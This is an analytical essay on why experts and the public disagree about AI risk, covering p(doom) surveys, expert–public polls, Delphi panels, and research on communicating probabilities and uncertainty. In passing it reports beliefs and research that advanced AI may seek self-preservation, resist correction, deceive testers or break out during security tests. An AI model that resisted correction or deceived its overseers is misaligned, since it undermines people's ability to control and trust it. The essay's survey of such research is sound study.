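Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that might explain why experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and how well they knew several technical ideas.

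Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers rated "we can always just turn off our AIs" 1.29 on average, while academics rated it 2.93. The groups agreed more about what to do. Overall, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstate them.

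Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of his respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risks.

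The link was weak, however. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity with the idea accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that answer (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People can also know a theory's vocabulary because they believe the theory, which doesn't make it true. When Field had respondents read a short text about AI, their views barely changed, whichever text they got.

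His results do help explain why the tournament's participants failed to persuade each other. If one expert pictures AI as a very good calculator and another pictures it as something more like a rival species, they will interpret the same evidence differently. The first will see a break-in during a security test as the result of a badly configured tool, while the second will see it as a warning.

### What defenders of the numbers can answer

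One defence is that people who act under uncertainty reveal a probability even if they don't state one, as Ramsey and Savage showed. Suppose a government normally pays up to £1 million to save a life, but refuses to spend £8 billion on a measure that it agrees would remove a tenth of the risk that AI will kill all eight billion people. If the probability of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the measure would save 8,000 lives on average (0.00001 × 0.1 × 8 billion), for which the government would normally pay up to £8 billion. By refusing, it acts as if it thinks extinction is less likely than that.

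This is a good reply to anyone who thinks they can avoid the judgement by declining to name a number. But it yields only an upper limit, and it assumes that the government values all those lives equally and believes the measure would work. Having to decide also doesn't make anyone better informed. A man who must bet on a horse race will reveal how likely he thinks each horse is to win, even if he has never heard of any of them. The Cosmos Institute adds that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one.

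Defenders can also argue that parts of the forecast are testable. We might split the probability of extinction into the chance that AI becomes far more capable than people, the chance that people then lose control of it, and the chance that this kills everyone. If one person puts these at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, their estimates of extinction are 9% and 0.09%, a hundredfold difference. They agree about how capable AI will become, so progress in AI can't settle their dispute. Experiments on whether models resist correction or deceive their testers might narrow the gap on control. The Cosmos Institute itself recommends this sort of research because the claims involved can be proved wrong, though it doubts that anyone can combine the results into a probability of extinction.

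So far, checking short-range predictions hasn't shown whose long-range risk estimates to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament participants' short-range predictions, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and the size of their long-range estimates. Worried and sceptical forecasters had made very similar predictions about the near future, so the events of the next few years could not show which side was right.

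Another objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can justify a p(doom) of 10%, nobody can justify one of 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't always follow this reasoning. They suggest that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about how probable extinction is with and without restrictions. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle may be sound for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

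Another reader noted that an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance that it hits the Earth if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist if nobody acted, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) therefore always includes assumptions about how hard people will try to avoid doom.

### No fact, an unknowable fact or a rough one

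One possible meaning of "Nobody knows the probability that AI will wipe us out" is that no such probability exists. Von Mises would have said so because the event can happen only once, and de Finetti because he thought probabilities were only people's degrees of belief. On this view, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are degrees of belief rather than estimates of a true value, so neither is inaccurate. Forecasters can still make mistakes, such as contradicting themselves by giving extinction a 10% chance by 2050 but a 5% chance by 2100, or ignoring evidence such as the incidents of 2026.

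It may instead mean that there is a correct figure but we can't determine it. If Stefánsson is right, that figure is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign if they knew everything relevant that anyone could know. Then at least one of the tournament's groups was wrong about the world, but nobody can say which. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to take this view, because a forecast can be a vast overestimate only if there is a correct figure for it to exceed. They also describe their objection as empirical and accept that better evidence could one day answer it.

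Or it may mean only that nobody knows the probability precisely. That is true of Waymo's injury rate, and a weaker version may be true of extinction. The evidence seems to exclude a credence of exactly 0, since nobody has shown that extinction is impossible. A figure of 99% also looks hard to defend, because it would require an average credence of about 99.7% in each of the three steps above, and nobody has seen even one of them happen. That still leaves both 0.38% and 20%, and someone who believes the first figure will probably worry much less than someone who believes the second.

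Someone who tells a frightened neighbour that the actual risk of extinction is 0.38% is quoting the median opinion of a group of good forecasters in 2022. That is true whether extinction has no true probability or has one that nobody can find, which philosophers may never settle. The forecasters' opinion may well be better than the neighbour's, but to show her that, he would have to explain how they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' reasons and judged them to be mostly speculation, no better founded than anyone else's.

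## What surveys comparing experts and the public measure

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same question. Surveys that compare experts with the general public usually ask looser questions, such as whether AI will be good for the country or how risky it seems. People may answer these differently because they expect different things to happen, or because they disagree about how bad a harm would be, how much it should count against the benefits, whom to trust, or who will be harmed.

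### Hopes for the country and for oneself

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 2024. One covered 5,410 adults and was weighted to represent the US population. The other covered 1,013 AI experts living in the US, drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

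| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than to harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
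| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The 39-percentage-point gap in the first row is in how many people expect AI to do the country good on balance, not in perceived risk. A person can expect a net benefit and still think serious harm quite likely. The experts were as worried as the public about misinformation and bias. Both groups had similarly low trust in companies, and in both, more people feared too little regulation than too much.

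The correct answer to the question about personal benefit differs from person to person. About three-quarters of the experts and of the public expected AI to leave fewer jobs for cashiers. If an AI researcher expects to gain from AI and a cashier expects to lose, both may be right. A third of the public said they were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, so their answers can't be counted as overestimates.

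The groups seem to disagree about what will happen to jobs overall, but that may not fully explain why the public worries more. If everyone who is highly concerned about job losses also expects fewer jobs, then about 64% of the experts who expect fewer jobs are highly concerned (25 ÷ 39), compared with about 88% of the members of the public who expect fewer jobs (56 ÷ 64). If the share of experts expecting fewer jobs rose to the public's 64%, and the same proportion of them were highly concerned, 41% of all experts would be highly concerned (0.64 × 64%), still well below the public's 56%. The remaining difference might reflect how bad people think unemployment is, or how likely they think they are to become unemployed themselves.

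The gap a survey finds between experts and the public may also depend on whether its questions are about "workers" or "you". Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites another Pew survey, in which 62% of 11,004 adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers over 20 years but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves.

### Seventy-one possible futures

Some surveys ask about likelihood, risk and benefit separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. A peer-reviewed version,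 *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026, but most of the answers date from early 2023, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100, with the experts' rating first and the public's second. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a gap of up to about 25 points in a single row could easily be due to chance.

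| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| *Average of all 71 scenarios* | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | −4 / −20 |

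How the two groups disagree varies by row. Both think driverless cars are coming, but the public thinks they will be much riskier. Both see about the same personal risk in AI destroying many jobs, but the public rates it far more negatively. The largest gap on the destruction of humanity is in likelihood, which experts rate much lower than the public does, though they also rate the outcome as worse. Experts are also more inclined than the public to expect AI to favour some groups of people over others.

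"Likelihood" here means the chance that the scenario happens, so respondents did not estimate the probability that a driverless car would injure them. They also had to decide for themselves what "risk" covered, and it is hard to tell what they meant. If they had meant severity, the destruction of humanity should have scored highest, but both groups rated it as less risky than an AI that knows everything about them. Perhaps they rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely.

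Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much weight people give to risk and benefit. For each group, they fitted an equation that predicts a person's average value rating from their average risk and benefit ratings. Among the public, value ratings were 3.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in perceived risk and 7.0 points higher for every 10-point increase in perceived benefit. For the experts, the figures were 2.0 and 6.2. The public therefore gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

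It would be natural to conclude that the experts like AI more because they discount its risks, but the study's own numbers suggest otherwise. We can put the public's average ratings for risk (35) and benefit (−5) into the experts' equation, which starts from a baseline of −10. The result is

−10 − 0.195 × 35 + 0.623 × (−5) ≈ −20,

which is the value the public actually gave. So experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would, on average, have liked the scenarios no better, even with their own weights. The gap in value comes from the ratings, and mostly from the ratings of benefit. By the experts' equation, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 13 of the 16 points between the groups and the difference in perceived risk for only about 3. The experts were more positive mainly because they thought AI would be more useful.

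The evidence for a difference in weights is also weaker than it looks. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, a 10-point rise in risk went with a fall in value of 4.8 points among experts and 5.0 among the public. These weights are also only correlations. Someone who likes the idea of AI teaching students may call it useful for that reason.

### Agreeing on every probability

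Two people can give different answers to "How risky is it?" even if they agree about all the probabilities. Suppose a city wants an AI to decide whose housing benefit to stop. Nadia designs such systems, and Paul receives the benefit. They accept the same figures:

- The city's staff wrongly stop payments to 80 of its 10,000 claimants each year.
- The AI would wrongly stop payments to 50.
- There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that stops everyone's payments for a month.

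The fault adds 10 to the expected number of people who wrongly lose money (0.001 × 10,000), so the AI's total is 60. Nadia calls the system low-risk because 60 is less than 80. Paul calls it high-risk because 10,000 households that can't pay their rent in the same month would overwhelm every charity in the city, including his. On a six-point scale, Nadia ticks 2 and Paul ticks 5. A survey would record this as a difference in perceived risk, but neither could remove it by telling the other a fact about the system. If the survey asked about the risk to them personally, Nadia could tick 1 just because she doesn't claim housing benefit.

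Many people may be in Paul's position. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who is most vulnerable to AI's risks and who is most responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

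### Experts who are more worried

That study is also evidence that experts are not always calmer than the public. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average probability for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Even with practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%.

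These numbers are hard to interpret. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The panel's answers don't imply that figure, because the categories overlap and one disaster could fall under several of them. The threshold for a catastrophe also treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally severe. That works out at $100,000 per death, far less than governments in rich countries usually spend to prevent one. Two experts could both answer "15%" when one was thinking of a stock-market crash and the other of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

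The Delphi panel's answers are compatible with those of Pew's experts, because a researcher could tell Pew that she expects AI to be good for the country and tell Saeri and colleagues that it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The two groups were also chosen differently. Pew looked for people who work on AI, while Saeri and colleagues looked for people who could judge AI's risks, and who may have been more worried to begin with.

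Experts' views can also vary with where they work. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was much smaller for confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, which 56% and 48% had little or none of. People inside companies may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or may think well of their employers, but the survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

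A different panel of technology experts was more worried than the public about some harms and less worried about others. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports that 70% of the experts and 37% of the public expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive. The figures were 79% and 66% for privacy, and 43% and 55% for employment.

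Which people a survey samples can matter more than whether they are experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap survey answers. Of the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of the practitioners, and 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect in the future. These practitioners were therefore more pessimistic about the future than the public in Pew's survey, 35% of whom expected a negative effect. The two surveys differ in country, date and wording, and Pew's respondents could say that the good and bad effects would be equal. But comparing Loakman and Lin's practitioners with Pew's public would suggest that people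 who work on AI fear it more than everyone else does.

### From "less worried" to "the public is wrong"

Suppose the taxi company's spokesman shows the council Pew's figures and argues that the public must be overestimating the risk of AI because experts are less worried about it. His conclusion follows only if the experts can judge the risk in question reliably, they mean the same thing by "risk" as the public does, and neither the way they were chosen nor their own interests skewed their answers.

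An author at an AI conference may know a lot about machine learning but little about traffic, unemployment or politics. In the German study, 62 of the 119 experts described their own knowledge of AI as only "basic" or "well-informed". Half of the experts finished the survey's 75 ratings in under ten minutes, so they spent at most about eight seconds on each, which is too short to model a risk. The experts' answers were perceived risks, like the public's, and the spokesman can't treat them as measurements of the actual risk. Even in fields older than AI, Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public.

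Nadia and Paul show what goes wrong when people mean different things by "risk". A better survey for the spokesman would ask both groups for the chance that one of the taxis injures somebody in the city next year. If the experts said 2% and the public said 40%, they would be disagreeing about the probability of the same event.

Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 experts and about 13% completed the survey, so its results represent only those who replied. Nobody knows whether AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer. Most of the experts who replied were men, and 63% of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

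The effect of self-interest on people's answers is harder to check. Loakman and Lin suggest that AI practitioners may have a conflict of interest over copyright, because they could gain from building products faster. In their survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without consent. Sjöberg found that, for other technologies, experts responsible for managing a risk judge it to be drastically smaller, which also suggests that self-interest may affect judgment. But people with an interest can still be right, and members of the public have interests too, such as a lorry driver who fears for his job.

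Even if the spokesman's argument fails on one of these points, the public may still be wrong. The German public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity within ten years than the experts did, and may well have overestimated the risk. But we would need evidence about AI to show this, such as what the systems of 2023 could do and how fast they were improving, because the size of the gap between the two groups can't show that the public was wrong.

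The same conditions apply when the experts are the more frightened group. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), who helped to lead the Delphi study, writes that 94% of Australians expect AI to be as safe as aviation, while experts assess it as 4,000 times riskier. Noetel calls this a "safety gap". But "expect" can mean "demand", as when a teacher expects homework on time. If Australians are demanding that AI be that safe, they haven't estimated its risk and could believe all of the experts' figures, so the gap wouldn't show that they underestimate the danger.

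### Where technical knowledge should count

Experts do know more about AI than the public. In Pew's surveys, 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. The experts' knowledge should carry weight on questions about what AI systems can do, how they fail and whether a proposed fix would work. For example, 51% of the experts thought AI could already drive people around better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19% of the public. Waymo's later injury figures suggest that the experts were closer to the truth, although Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in general rather than with professionals.

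Judging the risk to jobs takes several kinds of knowledge. Of Pew's experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The experts probably know better than the public when trucks will be able to drive themselves. But the number of jobs also depends on wages, laws, unions and demand for freight, which an economist may understand better than an engineer. A driver who says that losing his job would be a disaster because nobody else in his town is hiring may know more than either of them about how severe the harm would be.

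The same division applies to broader fears. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's director of science and society research, reports that the public's unease comes from fears that AI will degrade core human abilities and that it is fundamentally uncontrollable. People who test whether models obey instructions have evidence about control. Teachers and psychologists are the people to ask whether children who rely on AI for homework learn to write, and parents can judge as well as engineers how much it would matter if they didn't.

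## How lay audiences take in probabilities and uncertainty

Suppose the taxi company's engineer has a well-founded estimate of how often the cars will injure someone, and she wants the council to understand it. The councillors' beliefs will depend partly on her evidence and partly on how she words it. Psychologists have tested how people interpret percentages, ranges and words like "likely", and a few researchers have recently tested messages about AI. Most of these experiments measure whether people change their answers, agree with one another or trust the source. An answer can change without becoming more accurate, so it matters what standard each experiment uses.

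### "A fair chance"

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess the CIA's plan to invade communist Cuba. According to Scientific American, they put the chance of success at 30%, but the report that reached Kennedy called it "a fair chance".

The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the defence secretary that February survives, and it gives the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" but no percentage. The Joint Chiefs were assessing an early version of the plan, with a landing near the city of Trinidad. They were fairly optimistic about the first days of fighting, but wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Replacing "a fair chance" with "30%" would have made the memorandum clearer, but a reader would still have needed to know about that condition.

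The forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what probability they would assign to "a fair chance". According to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. This was only an informal poll, but if the chiefs did mean 30%, half the participants took the phrase to mean at least twice that probability.

People who write an estimate together can also mean different odds by the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they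 had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" and "likely" both meant a chance of roughly 63% to 87%. British intelligence analysts now use "likely" for 55% to 75%, so an 80% chance is "likely" on Kent's scale but not on theirs. A scale helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey no more than a general impression. Kent admitted that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully he chose his words.

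People who answered a later CIA questionnaire gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions. They agreed fairly well about "likely" and "probable" but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". People in policy offices consistently gave lower figures than intelligence analysts, so a warning may have sounded weaker to the officials who had to act on it than to the analysts who wrote it.

In these cases, a reader has understood correctly if they take away the probability the writer meant. Someone who takes Kent's 65% for 20% has misunderstood him, even if 65% was a poor estimate. Many warnings about AI use the words whose meaning people agreed on least. If a scientist says that AI "might" cause a catastrophe, one listener may think of 1% and another of 40%, and both figures are consistent with what she said.

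### "A 30% chance of rain"

The engineer could avoid these words by giving a percentage, but then her listeners have to work out what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked which of these was the best interpretation of "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", and which was the worst:

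- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Gigerenzer and colleagues counted the last answer as correct because meteorologists check their forecasts by counting days. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it. In the European cities, only between a fifth and a third did, and people picked it as the worst answer more often than either of the others. "A percentage of days is most absurd," said one person in Milan. Most Europeans preferred "30% of the time", a serious misunderstanding because it means that rain is certain and only its duration is in doubt.

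People who had lived with forecasts that give a probability of rain for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer. Greek media didn't use these forecasts, while American media had used them since 1965 and Dutch media since 1975. People in Amsterdam still did much worse than New Yorkers.

The same confusion can arise in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He had meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem. When he began saying this instead, his patients seemed less anxious.

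People who can't explain a probability may still use it sensibly. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the correct interpretation, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region". LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research suggesting that non-experts can make good use of probabilities in weather forecasts. Rain is common enough for people to learn when to carry an umbrella without knowing how meteorologists define the percentage, but they can't get that kind of practice with forecasts of human extinction.

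Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that experts should name the class of events a probability refers to. An engineer counting faulty cars can do this, but nobody can name such a class for a p(doom). One young woman in Athens explained a 30% chance of rain by saying, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A forecaster of extinction might have to appeal to similar imagined cases, and listeners could reasonably ask how she arrived at the number.

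### Ninety survive or ten die

Even when people know exactly what a number refers to, the way it is worded can change what they decide. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of every 100 patients would survive, and others read how many would die.

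| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. They explain that reducing immediate deaths from 10 to 0 seems a bigger advantage than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students who knew statistics, than among patients. Kunreuther and Slovic cite the same experiment but reverse the two percentages given by Tversky, who was one of the original researchers, and Kahneman.

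This experiment tests whether people make the same choice when the same information is worded differently. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. The experiment can't show which wording led to better decisions, because neither treatment is the correct choice for everyone. Surgery offers a better chance of living for five years and radiation a better chance of surviving the next few months, and a patient could reasonably care more about either.

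A risk can therefore seem larger or smaller even when neither the danger nor the evidence has changed. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction, which someone could also correctly report as a 97% chance of avoiding it. The lung cancer experiment suggests that the two versions might affect people quite differently, although it involved a choice of treatment, not a forecast. The results for physicians suggest that experts would be affected too.

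### Ranges and hedges

The engineer may worry that the council will stop trusting her if she admits that her estimate is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear, with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings on seven-point scales.

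| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty whether it came as a range or a sentence, but the sentence lowered trust much more. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 with the range was small enough to be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 of a standard deviation, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't seem to notice that it expressed any uncertainty.

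The results were similar for immigration figures, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to a range or a sentence much as everyone else did. In another test, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

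Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. Adding a sentence that said the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12.

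These averages may hide differences between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An engineer who gives the council a range may gain some members' trust and lose others', even if average trust stays the same.

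Readers should trust a figure less if it could easily be wrong, and van der Bles and colleagues accept that a fall in trust can be a reasonable response. The fall should be larger when the uncertainty is greater. In the second experiment, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. They seemed to notice that there was a range without paying much attention to its width, perhaps because they didn't know what width was normal for unemployment figures.

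That could be a problem for forecasts about AI, where the ranges are much wider. In the third experiment, the top of the range for a fall in unemployment was about 13 times the bottom (215,000 ÷ 17,000). For the middle half of the tournament experts' answers about extinction, the top was 48 times the bottom (12 ÷ 0.25). The extinction range also shows how much people disagree, whereas the unemployment range shows how far off one survey may be. The experiments on official statistics provide little evidence about whether listeners would understand this difference.

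### Before and after a talk on extinction

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

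Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, analysed optional, anonymous surveys that attendees filled in before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Afterwards, 29 of the 89 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

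Because people chose from seven bands, these counts may miss some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged, but a move from 59% to 61% would count as an increase.

Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down, though Kestin and Soares warn that ten people are too few to show a trend. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they hadn't known much before.

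The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so the event is the obvious explanation for most of the change. But without a control group, we can't tell how much came from the arguments and how much from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the same room, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. A second audience that heard a sceptic might have moved just as far in the other direction. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results.

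The people who came to a talk with that title were also unusual. Their median estimate was around 50% before Soares began, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience was told to assume that development would continue largely unimpeded and the researchers were not, which may explain part of the gap.

Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It may well be, but people also become more confident when someone persuades them of something false. The average listener's estimate moved away from the researchers' 5% and towards Yudkowsky's 95%, so whether it improved depends on which of these the evidence favours a figure near.

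### Warnings about extinction and about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions. In online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

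Unlike the Harvard survey, these experiments compared people who had read different messages. Hoes also doesn't seem to have favoured the extinction warnings, since she called such scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her announcement and objects to the phrase, but points out that any bias she had would have worked against her finding.

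The experiments measured how much concern people said they felt, and they show that a person can worry about two things at once. But newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited time, so warnings about extinction could still push present harms off a front page or a parliamentary agenda. A survey of individual readers wouldn't detect that effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would get the public involved. They argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises when messages deal with harms closer to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and they report message tests that support this. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which have good reason to prefer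 messages that move people. Greater concern after a message about jobs than after one about extinction doesn't show that AI is more likely to destroy jobs than humanity, or that listeners understand either risk better than before.

Researchers can test what people know about AI against a standard of accuracy. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans about scenarios in which a chatbot goes wrong, and used the consensus of eight experts to settle which kind of failure each scenario showed. This method works for testing whether people recognise a failure that has already happened in a story. Expert consensus couldn't provide a similar standard for the probability of extinction, because AI experts disagree about it so widely.

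### Whether listeners can tell a frequency from a credence

If the spokesman says that 3% of the company's cars had a fault last year, he is reporting a count, whereas a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 would be a degree of belief. None of these studies tests whether listeners can tell the difference.

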